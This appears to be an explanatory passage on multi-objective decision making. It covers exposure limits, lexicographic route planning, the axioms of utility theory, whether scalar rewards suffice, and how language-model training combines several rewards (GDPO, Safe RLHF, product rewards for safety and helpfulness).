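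Regulators already limit each worker's exposure over more than one timescale, and a low dose for one worker cannot offset an excess for another. The European Union's radiation directive, Euratom (2013), sets the limit at 20 millisieverts in a single year. National authorities may allow up to 50 in special circumstances, provided that the worker's annual average over any five consecutive years stays within 20.

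For some substances, employers can't legally use rotation to meet the exposure limit. The US rule in eCFR's *Chromium (VI)* prohibits exposing any employee above the limit and forbids employers to rotate staff between jobs to comply. The asbestos standard of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, also bans rotation for this purpose. Employers must first reduce exposure where they can, for example with ventilation, and add respirators if that isn't enough. In the simulated company, rotation lowers employee 1's monthly dose from 525 to 405 but raises the total for all three employees from 1,065 to 1,221, because less skilled people do the dangerous work. If even small doses carry some risk, the higher total is a real harm, which a utility function that treats doses below 400 as seemingly safe largely hides.

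## Route planning with strict priorities: preferences that no utility function represents

A legal exposure limit takes priority over output, so an employer can't make up for breaking it by producing more. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) builds priorities into a route planner for a car that can drive itself only where the speed limit is at least 30 miles per hour.

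The planner minimizes two quantities, travel time and fatigue. Travel time is the number of seconds on the road plus five for each intersection. Fatigue is the time a tired driver spends driving manually, and is close to zero otherwise. A state consists of the previous and current intersections, whether the driver is tired, and whether the car is driving itself. At each intersection the planner chooses the next road and, if the road allows it, whether the car should drive itself. An attentive driver becomes tired with probability 0.1.

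The order of the objectives depends on the driver. For a tired driver, fatigue comes first. For an attentive driver, time comes first, but the planner may add up to ten seconds to the expected travel time if this reduces fatigue. This allowance is called slack. Suppose there are three routes home, and that manual driving is the measure of fatigue:

| Route | Travel time (seconds) | Manual driving (seconds) |
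|---|---|---|
| Direct | 600 | 300 |
| Mixed | 608 | 200 |
| Highway | 616 | 50 |

A tired driver gets Highway. An attentive driver would get Direct if there were no slack. With ten seconds of slack, Direct and Mixed both qualify, and the attentive driver gets Mixed because it involves less manual driving.

### From priorities to a policy

Wray and colleagues call their algorithm Lexicographic Value Iteration (LVI). It works as follows:

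1. Group the states by their order of priorities, here attentive and tired.
2. In one group, apply the Bellman equation repeatedly to the top objective until the values of the states stop changing.
3. In each state, discard every action that falls short of the best one on this objective by more than a small amount η.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next objective, using only the remaining actions.
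5. Do the same for the other group, and keep going round the groups until no value changes.

The amount η is smaller than the total slack δ because losses add up over a trip. The algorithm sets η = (1 − γ)δ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and ten seconds of slack, each decision may lose one second. If every decision does, the discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 seconds, which is within the slack. But this limit would also rule out a single turn that added eight seconds and caused no later delay, so the attentive driver might never be offered Mixed. Wray and colleagues say that designers can relax the bound in practice.

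They tested the planner on road maps of parts of ten US cities, with 400 to 3,608 states. On a map of central Boston, it sent attentive drivers along a more direct route and tired drivers along a longer one where the car could drive itself. LVI took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as a planner with fixed weights. For New York, the largest problem, it took four and a half hours on an ordinary processor and under nine minutes on a graphics processor. These results show that the method runs in a practical amount of time and that its routes look sensible, but the tests did not measure how much it would reduce real drivers' fatigue.

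Fixed weights can't always reproduce a policy that follows strict priorities. Wray and colleagues construct a problem with four states in which the planner should always stay where it is. In two of the states, this requires weights of exactly 1/3 and 2/3, and in the other two it requires 2/3 and 1/3. These requirements conflict because the order of priorities differs between states.

Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) point out in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* that LVI may miss the best policy and can return one that is arbitrarily worse. They instead solve a series of problems, keeping the same order of priorities throughout. The first problem minimises time, and the second minimises fatigue among policies whose expected time is within ten seconds of that minimum. The best policy may then have to randomise. In the example, taking Highway on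 62.5 per cent of trips and Direct on the rest averages 610 seconds, with 144 seconds of manual driving compared with 200 on Mixed.

### Too many levels for one number

Without slack, the planner's preferences are *lexicographic*. The planner compares two options on the first objective and considers the second objective only if they tie exactly on the first. A dictionary orders words the same way, letter by letter.

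No utility function can represent a strict-priority order if the attributes are continuous. Let safety x and speed y each be any number from 0 to 1, with safety first, and suppose some function u gives the preferred option in every pair the higher number.

For each level of safety x, u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0), because the agent prefers the faster of two equally safe routes. So each x has an interval of utilities from u(x, 0) to u(x, 1). If x′ is safer than x, the agent prefers even the slowest route at x′ to the fastest route at x, so u(x′, 0) is greater than u(x, 1). The interval for x′ lies above the interval for x, so no two intervals overlap.

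Every interval contains at least one fraction, and no fraction lies in two intervals, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of safety. But we can list all the fractions, and Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every number from 0 to 1. So u cannot exist, however complicated it is. Rodriguez-Soto credits the result to the economist Gérard Debreu.

Strict priority violates only *continuity*, one of the four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility. A person with lexicographic preferences can still rank every pair of options (completeness), has no cycles of preference (transitivity), and does not change their mind when both options are mixed with the same third one (independence). Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a fast,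 safe trip, B a slow, safe trip and C a crash. Any gamble with a chance of a crash is worse than B, and a gamble with no such chance is just A, which is better than B.

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that, without continuity, preferences that satisfy the other three axioms still have a utility, but it is a vector, and the person compares average vectors lexicographically. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend this to problems with many steps. If there is one kind of disaster that no benefit can outweigh, the vector needs only two entries, one for the probability of avoiding the disaster and one for everything else. They also prove that, with discounting, a finite problem of this kind always has a policy that is best from every starting state and never randomises.

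### When a large weight is enough

If safety has only a limited number of levels, a weighted sum can represent strict priority. Suppose any two different levels are at least 0.01 apart and speed still lies between 0 and 1. Let u = w × safety + speed. The safer of two options gains at least 0.01w from its safety and loses at most 1 on speed, so any w above 100 ranks it first. At w = 100, an option with safety 0.91 and speed 0 would tie with one with safety 0.90 and speed 1.

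With randomised policies, the agent's average scores can again fall between those of individual policies. An agent that chooses (0.91, 0) with probability 0.001 and (0.90, 0) otherwise averages (0.90001, 0). Strict priority ranks this above (0.90, 1), but a weighted sum does so only if the first objective's weight, w, is above 100,000. Smaller probabilities require larger weights, and no single weight is large enough for every probability.

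A designer seldom needs the whole ranking, though, only the best policy. In a known problem with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight on safety always ranks that policy first. There are finitely many policies that don't randomise, so there is a smallest gap in safety between those that differ. The weight only has to be large enough for this gap to outweigh any difference in the other objectives. Randomising can't improve on the best of these policies under a weighted sum.

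Rodriguez-Soto calls a utility function *quasi-representative* if it has the same best policies as the user's preferences, even if it ranks the other policies differently. In his example, an agent chooses among rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with strict priority for the first entry. The function 10x + y is quasi-representative because it also puts (1, 1) first.

He proves that such a function exists for any finite problem under three conditions. The preferences must rank every pair of results, they must be transitive, and each state must have at least one best policy. (The last condition fails for the utility function with a jump in the Deep Sea Treasure section, where every policy had a better one.)

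For preferences over average results, the proof constructs a utility function from the best value vectors for each state. These vectors are numbered from least to most preferred, with equal numbers for ties, and every other vector gets a utility of 0. The best attainable vector at any state has the highest utility of those attainable there, because any vector with a higher number would be preferred to it. The theorem covers strict priorities and many other preferences, but this function has little practical use. Its designer must already know the best policies, and a function that is zero almost everywhere gives no guidance to an agent that learns by small improvements, so the large weight is a better tool where it works.

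Rodriguez-Soto also states the theorem for average utility (ESR), but it is false in that case. Suppose a person's favourite policy is a fair coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they like other policies less the further the odds are from even. These preferences meet all three conditions. A policy that gives (1, 0) with probability p has an average utility of p × u(1, 0) + (1 − p) × u(0, 1). If p = 0.5 gives the highest value, the two utilities must be equal, and then every other p is just as good. The proof omits the constraint that the utilities of the outcomes determine the average utility of a gamble.

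### Penalties, limits and thresholds

Strict priority is one way to protect an important objective. The tired driver's planner could instead add a penalty to the travel time for each second of manual driving, or set a limit on manual driving and take the fastest route within it. With a threshold, which is a softer limit, the planner treats all routes that meet it as equally good on the first objective, and if none does, it chooses the one that comes closest.

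| Rule for the tired driver | Route chosen |
|---|---|
| Strict priority for less manual driving | Highway |
| Penalty below 0.064 per second of manual driving | Direct |
| Penalty above 0.064 | Highway |
| Limit of 200 seconds | Mixed |
| Limit of 40 seconds | None qualifies |
| Threshold of 40 seconds | Highway |

No penalty selects Mixed, for the same reason no weights select the middle treasures in Deep Sea Treasure. A limit can select it, but only if the designer knows what is achievable. Slack avoids this problem because it starts from the best available result, so at least one policy always qualifies, as Miura and colleagues note. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) uses a model that generalises both slack and limits. The model arranges the objectives in a graph instead of a list, with a separate allowance on each link.

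Shakerinava and colleagues compare the rules on a journey past a dangerous area. The agent cuts through part of the area to save distance under a penalty, but goes all the way round under strict priority. A limit can produce either path, and a limit of zero gives the same path as strict priority. Thresholds with an order of priority, like the 88 per cent target in Space Traders, are harder to learn. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds further shortcomings in the existing methods and proposes fixes.

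If a limit applies to the average over many trips, randomising helps again. Taking Direct on 60 per cent of trips and Highway on 40 per cent averages exactly 200 seconds of manual driving and 606.4 seconds of travel, which is faster than Mixed. Finding the best policy that doesn't randomise is harder. Miura and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem.

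A limit on the average also violates the independence axiom, which strict priority satisfies. With a limit of 200 seconds, Mixed is better than Direct because Direct exceeds the limit. If the agent instead takes Highway on half the trips, combining it with Direct averages 175 seconds of manual driving and combining it with Mixed averages 125, so both combinations are within the limit. The combination with Direct is then better because it takes 608 seconds instead of 612.

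### Any amount of speed for a trace of safety

An agent with strict priorities will give up any amount of a lower objective for the smallest gain in a higher one. A planner that puts safety first would add an hour to a trip to reduce the chance of a crash by one in a billion. Since every trip carries some risk, it would prefer not to drive at all. Wray and colleagues call strict orders too rigid for this reason, and Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such orders suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice.

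Strict priorities also cause a problem when the agent has to estimate its results, because two estimates of a crash probability are almost never exactly equal. The second objective would hardly ever matter, and random errors in estimating the first would determine most choices.

One defence of strict priorities is that ties are common in some problems. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an agent that must first reach a goal and, second, reach it quickly. If many policies are certain to reach the goal, speed decides between them. They also suggest keeping an AI system inside a restricted test environment as a possible first priority. This defence works as long as some policies achieve the first objective completely.

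Another argument for strict priorities is that nobody knows how to set the weights. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers self-driving cars, says that engineers have no intuitive guidelines for balancing the objectives by hand, and that a lexicographic order removes the need for explicit weights. But a strict order is itself an extreme position on the trade-off. An engineer's uncertainty about whether a small reduction in risk is worth ten seconds or a minute doesn't justify treating it as worth a week.

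The usual remedy is to allow some slack, but this makes the choice between two routes depend on what else is available. If roadworks close Direct, the attentive driver's fastest route is Mixed, at 608 seconds. Highway is eight seconds slower, which is within the slack, so the planner chooses it. When Direct reopens, the planner switches from Highway to Mixed, although neither route has changed. Comparing the routes two at a time produces a cycle: Mixed beats Direct, Highway beats Mixed, and Direct beats Highway because Highway is 16 seconds slower. No utility function can represent such a cycle, even with only three options.

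Slack is therefore a convenient rule for choosing, but not a consistent set of preferences. If the driver would accept ten more seconds of travel for less manual driving, it seems more natural to ask how much less they would require, which leads back to a trade-off between time and manual driving.

### Options that an agent cannot rank

A driver with strict priorities can still rank every pair of routes. Other people may have no settled preference between two options, which is different from finding them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of happiness and justice, which some philosophers consider incomparable. It also notes that Robert Aumann criticised the completeness axiom in 1962 for requiring too much of people.

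Suppose the attentive driver thinks that avoiding a second of manual driving is worth somewhere between 0.05 and 0.1 seconds of travel time, but can't be more precise. Direct is better than Highway at values below 0.064 and worse above it, so the driver can't rank them. Making Direct one second faster raises that threshold only to 0.068, which is still within the driver's range, so the driver still can't rank them. This means the driver didn't consider the original routes equally good, because then the one-second improvement would have made Direct better.

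Aumann showed that preferences with such gaps can still have a utility function that gives the preferred option a higher expected utility whenever there is a preference, but the function also ranks pairs that the person doesn't. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can describe the preferences exactly if the preferences satisfy independence and a form of continuity. One option is at least as good as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. The driver's set has one function for each value from 0.05 to 0.1. When outcomes are certain, Pareto dominance is the extreme case, in which the set contains every function that increases with each objective.

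Several rules can still guide a choice:

- *Discard an option if another one beats it under every function.* None of the three routes can be discarded in this way. Direct beats Mixed at 0.05 but not at 0.1, and Highway beats Mixed at 0.1 but not at 0.05.
- *Keep only options that are best under at least one function.* This removes Mixed, since either Direct or Highway is better at every value.
- *Choose the option with the smallest possible regret.* If utility is measured in seconds of travel time, Direct could turn out to be 9 seconds worse than the best route, Mixed 7 and Highway 3.5, so the driver takes Highway.
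- *Stay with the current option unless another is better under every function.* A driver who already uses Direct keeps using it.

The regret rule always gives an answer, up to ties, but it needs a common scale for the different functions, which the preferences do not provide. The rule that favours the current option protects against a sequence of swaps that leaves the agent worse off. Without it, a driver might switch from Direct to Highway, and later from Highway to a version of Direct that takes 601 seconds. The driver can't rank the two routes in either swap, but the final route is a second slower than the original. An agent can also ask its user another question, as IMO3 does. This makes sense when the gap reflects uncertainty about the user's wishes, but it won't help if the user has no preference to discover.

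### Whether one scalar reward is enough

These cases are relevant to a dispute about how to build intelligent agents. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. By reward they mean a single number, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. They regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

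In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that the single reward is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry. They argue that weighted sums miss some of the best trade-offs and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order. They also point out that evolution selects for reproductive success, but animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. An animal needs to respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days.

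The argument about weighted sums is weaker than it looks, because *AETDICE* turns a non-linear utility into a single reward by augmenting the state. The argument from lexicographic orders is stronger, but in a known, finite problem, designers can still find the right policy by giving the higher-priority objective a large enough weight. The lexicographic argument matters most when designers must specify the goal before they know the environment.

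*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which a scalar reward can express a goal. The paper treats a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy the four classical axioms and a fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*. Under this fifth axiom, adding the same event to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which may depend on the event. An earlier event can therefore make later ones matter less, but it can't reverse which of them is better.

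Each axiom excludes preferences from the cases above:

| Axiom | Preferences that break it |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The driver who can't rank Direct and Highway |
| Transitivity | Comparing routes two at a time with slack |
| Independence | A limit on average manual driving |
| Continuity | Strict priority for safety |
| Temporal γ-indifference | The fairness problem, where the better second payment depends on the first |

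An augmented state repairs the last of these, as Bowling and colleagues note for a similar problem with a penalty for variable results.

The theorem allows more than the usual sum of rewards, because the discount factor can change from step to step. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that two related theorems need the same allowance. Whether a scalar reward is enough also depends on what counts as a goal. If the goal is just to make an agent follow one particular policy that doesn't randomise or use memory, a scalar reward is always enough. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs one that gives +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. But whoever writes that reward must already know what the agent should do, and people usually give an agent a goal because they don't know what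 it should do.

The mathematics is settled, but it remains an open question whether every reasonable goal must satisfy the axioms. Bowling and colleagues conclude that limits on averages do not always fit their notion of a goal. A regulator who has to enforce such a limit could instead conclude that the notion is too narrow. The case for continuity is fairly good, since very few people would accept an hour's delay to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. Completeness is harder to defend as a requirement of reason, because being unable to rank two options isn't necessarily a mistake.

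Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on the axioms. They argue that separate objectives let an agent adapt quickly to new priorities, as with successor features.

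## Language models trained on several rewards

Training a language model on feedback follows the same loop as the website that recommends articles. The prompt is the context, the whole response is the action, and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness form the reward vector. The model is the policy because it gives every possible response a probability. Lu and Jiang (2026) use this description in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* and treat each response as a run of one step.

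Some scores come from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem or counts words. Others come from a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which response they would prefer.

### Why the best policy still randomises

With fixed weights w and no other concern, the best policy would always give the response with the highest weighted score. But reward models make mistakes, and a policy that pursues their scores too hard ends up exploiting those mistakes. Developers therefore often penalise distance from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For a prompt x, the policy then maximises

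E[w·r(x,a)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σₐ π(a|x) log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The setting β determines how large the penalty for that divergence is.

To find the best policy, put both terms under one sum:

−β Σₐ π(a|x) log[ π(a|x) / (π_ref(a|x) exp(w·r(x,a)/β)) ].

The denominators add up to some number Z(x) instead of 1. Dividing them by Z(x) gives a proper policy π*, and the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π*. So the best policy is

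π*(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x) exp(w·r(x,a)/β).

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) sets out the same steps for a single reward.

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the weights are (0.7, 0.3), and β = 0.5. The new probabilities are proportional to e^(0.7/0.5) = 4.06 and e^(0.3/0.5) = 1.82, which makes them 0.69 and 0.31. This policy scores 0.54 after the penalty, compared with 0.50 for the reference model and 0.35 for always giving the first response.

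The utility function here is a weighted sum, as it was for the website, where there was no reason to randomise. Here the penalty provides one because it isn't linear in the probabilities. Each further shift towards the first response increases the penalty by more than the one before. On the website, any weight on clicks between 0.5 and 0.8 led to the same policy, but here the probability of the first response rises smoothly from 0.12 to 0.88 as its weight goes from 0 to 1. The size of the weights also matters, since doubling both has the same effect as halving β and raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.83.

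The penalty only partly solves the problem with weighted sums seen in Deep Sea Treasure. Suppose there is a third, equally likely response with rewards (0.4, 0.4). With the penalty, it gets a probability of 0.27, but no weights that add up to 1 can make it the most likely response, because one of the other two always scores at least 0.5.

### What recent training runs traded

In January 2026 researchers at NVIDIA traded accuracy against length. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition maths with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They compared GRPO, a standard method that adds the rewards first, with their own GDPO, which rescales each reward before adding. These are the results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition:

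| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Both rewards, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Both rewards, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length reward only for correct answers, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Length reward only for correct answers, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

One way to try to recover the lost accuracy is to lower the weight on length. When Liu and colleagues cut it from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of overlong answers barely changed. It rose clearly only at 0.25. Keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, so the model learned to keep them short even at half the original weight.

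Changing the form of the utility function worked better. If c is 1 for a correct answer and l is 1 for a short one, the sum c + l gives a short wrong answer the same score as a long correct one. Rewarding short answers only when they are correct gives c + c × l, which scores the short wrong answer 0 and the long correct one 1. This is the multilinear form from the airport study, without a separate term for length. The weight on length also had a steadier effect on behaviour with this reward.

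Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining rewards and found a similar loss of accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on maths problems with an ordinary weighted sum of accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and accuracy ended at 0.36. It ended at 0.54 when they trained on accuracy alone, so most of the loss came from the other two objectives. Across ten methods, including one of their own, and three small models, accuracy fell well below its peak in 19 of 30 runs while another objective improved. Eighteen of those 19 runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models, so the result depends heavily on the model. In a separate task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. They became more faithful to the source, but their coverage of it fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

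Their explanation is that, in a small training step, an objective rises if its reward has a positive covariance with the combined score, meaning that responses with high combined scores also tend to do well on that objective. In the two-response example, the second objective has a covariance of −0.1 with the combined score. Multiplying this by the step size, here 1/β = 2, gives a predicted fall of 0.2. The actual fall is from 0.50 to 0.31. However, the rule describes only one step at a time, and it did not predict the late fall in maths accuracy, where the covariance was almost never negative.

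Lu and Jiang's remedy raises an objective's weight when its covariance drops below a target. In the strongest version, accuracy ended at 0.44 instead of 0.36, while conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. By then accuracy had 74 per cent of the total weight, so the method had in effect replaced the designer's utility function with one that gives more weight to accuracy.

### Normalising before or after adding

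GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and adds up each response's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average total from each total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. Training makes responses with positive scores after this step more likely. GDPO subtracts and divides for each reward separately, then adds the results.

The order of adding and normalising can change which response scores higher. Suppose correctness and format each have a weight of 1, and their standard deviations within the group are 2 and 0.5. One response scores two points higher on correctness, and the other scores one point higher on format. If we add first, the more correct response leads by one. If we normalise first, a point of correctness counts for 1/2 and a point of format for 1/0.5 = 2, so the better-formatted response leads by one. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy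 Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that adding first weights the rewards by w, while normalising first weights them by w/σ, where σ is each reward's standard deviation.

Whether to add the rewards or normalise them first depends on what the designer wants the weights to do. As with the airport's attributes, a weight means nothing until someone states the unit. A designer who has decided what one point of each reward is worth should add first. One who wants each reward to have a similar influence, whatever its scale, should normalise first, but σ changes as the model learns. If σ is calculated over the whole batch and the share of well-formatted responses rises from 50 to 99 per cent, σ falls from 0.5 to about 0.1, and a point for format counts about five times as much.

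Liu and colleagues give a different reason for normalising each reward before adding them up. With two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO treats totals of 0 and 1 the same as totals of 0 and 2, since both pairs become −0.71 and 0.71 after normalisation. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the better response passes both tests and the other passes neither. On a test of how well models call software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO scored 32.8 per cent for accuracy and 80.7 per cent for format, against 30.2 and 76.3 per cent under GRPO. Part of the gain in format may reflect the format reward's larger effective weight, but that would not explain the gain in accuracy.

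Separate normalisation still leaves the rewards with unequal influence. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Sparse Rewards Count* that a reward gives no training signal on a prompt where all the responses score the same. With four responses per prompt, a reward that half of all responses earn gives a signal on 87.5 per cent of prompts, while one that 95 per cent earn gives a signal on only 18.5 per cent. Their method multiplies the rarer signal by the square root of the ratio of these percentages, here about 2.2. With this method, the format score reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 training steps, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. Final accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 51.2 per cent for the best version of the method and 50.4 per cent for GDPO, so the main benefit was speed.

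When rewards rise and fall together, a weighted sum counts what they share several times. Olaleye and colleagues therefore remove the correlation before applying the weights. With weights of 1.0 and 0.3, this gives the second reward a negative weight once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a maths experiment where the two rewards were nearly identical, the model learned to get the format wrong, and its format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. With three or four rewards on tool calling, the method increased the training reward by almost 4 per cent but did not improve accuracy on new problems.

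A designer whose utility is a weighted sum of the rewards doesn't need this correction, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are correlated. If two rewards measure the same quality, the list of attributes counts that quality twice, as it did when people split an objective into parts, and the simplest fix is to lower their weights.

Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges noise. If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the variation in a reward model's scores is error, and the division makes that error as large as a real difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved quality and diversity with a learned reward model. Dropping it made little difference on maths problems, where a program marks the answers exactly.

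### Products and soft minimums

OpenAI used a product of two scores in training GPT-5. Each response to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). Helpfulness includes offering a safe alternative or explaining a refusal. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request scores (1, 0), a flat refusal (0.2, 1) and a general outline without operational details (0.6, 1). The products are 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so the outline gets the highest reward. A weighted sum with 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety would rank the full answer first, with 0.80 against 0.68 for the outline.

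This method multiplies each response's scores before averaging, so it uses average utility (ESR), and a model gets no reward for alternating between helpful but unsafe responses and safe but useless ones. The product doesn't strictly rule out violations, however, since a fully helpful answer with a minor violation, at (1, 0.7), would still beat the outline.

In a controlled comparison with training based on refusals, human reviewers judged 90 per cent of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87 per cent for the model trained on refusals. They found the new model more helpful in 53 per cent of pairs and less helpful in 30 per cent. Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent for the earlier model o3, though the two models differ in many other ways. Even the controlled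 comparison changed the example answers and the safety policy's approach along with the reward, so it doesn't show how much multiplying the rewards contributed.

At Apple, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, replaced the average of the normalised scores Z₁ to Z_M with a soft minimum:

A = −(1/k) log[ (e^(−kZ₁) + … + e^(−kZ_M)) / M ].

As k approaches 0, this becomes the plain average, and as k grows, it approaches the lowest score. With k = 1, a response that scores 2 on one reward and −2 on the other gets −1.33, while one that scores 0 on both gets 0. The plain average is 0 for both responses.

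They trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions, with 5 to 17 criteria per question, and tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the results over five runs were:

| Combination | Best score during training | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of normalised criteria (GDPO) | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| One overall mark from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |
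| Soft minimum | 0.254 | 0.217 |

The soft minimum helped mainly by preventing the collapse late in training. At its best, it performed only slightly better than a single overall score, and the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

The formula applies to scores relative to the group, so it gives a criterion less protection when most responses fail it. If 15 of 16 responses meet a criterion, the one that fails scores about −3.8 and is penalised heavily. If 15 of 16 fail, each failure scores only about −0.25, however important the criterion is. Montero and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't follow declared priorities unless the designer adds weights after normalising.

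The strictest way to combine rewards is to reward only responses that pass every check. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes the practical drawback that if no response in a group passes every check, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Rewarding the share of checks passed avoids this, but treats every failed check as equally bad.

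### Earlier ways to set the trade-off

A weighted sum requires the designer to choose the weights before training. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023) had the designer choose only a limit on average harmfulness. They asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model R on the first ranking and a cost model C on the second. Harmful responses have a cost above zero. The language model then trains on R − λC, and the weight λ adjusts during training, rising while the average cost is above the limit and falling while it is below. Human evaluators found Alpaca-7B significantly more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of this training.

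Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit as a condition on every response, but this was too hard to train, so they limited the average cost instead. Nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, so a model can meet the limit while giving a very harmful response one time in ten. The utility of the average (SER) has this weakness when single outcomes matter. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor that puts the condition on the whole distribution of costs.

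Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, postponed the choice of reward weights until after training. They trained one copy of LLaMA-7B for each reward, then averaged the copies' parameters in whatever proportion the user preferred. On news summaries, with one reward for completeness and one for factual accuracy, two training runs gave a range of trade-offs close to that from many runs with different reward weights.

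The formula for the penalised optimum suggests why this can work. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) shows that if the weights add up to 1, the best policy for the weighted reward is proportional to the product of the best policies for the single rewards, each raised to the power of its weight. In the two-response example, the single-reward policies give the first response probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and combining the policies with powers of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.69 again. Averaging parameters would produce exactly this product if the log-odds between responses were linear in the parameters. In a real network they aren't, so averaging only approximates the product, and it works best when the copies have stayed close to their common starting point.

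A single model can also take the weights as an input, so that one network replaces a whole convex coverage set of policies. *One Model for All* (2026) compares a Llama model of this kind with training at five fixed sets of weights and reports better control over the trade-off, though reward models, not people, scored the results. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) takes a middle course, using a small set of models to cover many preferences.

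### Serving people whose values differ

Rame and colleagues object that when the trade-off is fixed before training, engineers choose it, and the model is aligned with the researchers who designed the study. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) propose using several objectives to represent everyone a system affects, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Each objective could stand for one value, such as personal freedom or environmental impact, or for one person. In the fullest version, the objectives are values, each person has their own utility function over them, and another function combines the people's utilities. In 2024 they knew of no agent that did all this.

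Suppose three people share a model and judge it by its average helpfulness and harmlessness. Ana weights these 0.9 and 0.1, Ben 0.5 and 0.5, and Cleo 0.2 and 0.8.

| Policy | Value vector | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Gini (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 1.86 | 0.56 | 0.212 |
| Middle | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 0.216 |
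| Cautious | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.74 | 0.52 | 0.168 |

Open has the highest sum of utilities, but it suits Cleo badly. Middle has the highest product of utilities (Nash welfare) and also scores highest on the generalised Gini function, which favours the worst-off person.

If each user can have their own setting, Ana can get Open and Cleo can get Cautious, with no need to compromise. This works well for tone or length, for example. It doesn't settle how far a model should help with a dangerous request, because the people at risk don't choose the setting. Vamplew and colleagues therefore count everyone affected by the system's decisions, not only its users.

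**Who sets the utility function.** The last three columns differ, so someone still has to choose between them. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a function written in advance would be very difficult to get right and might represent only average preferences, neglecting minorities. They propose computing a set of policies instead and letting people choose by consultation or vote, which is slow and has other problems. For example, if three voters rank the policies ABC, BCA and CAB, every policy loses to another by two votes to one.

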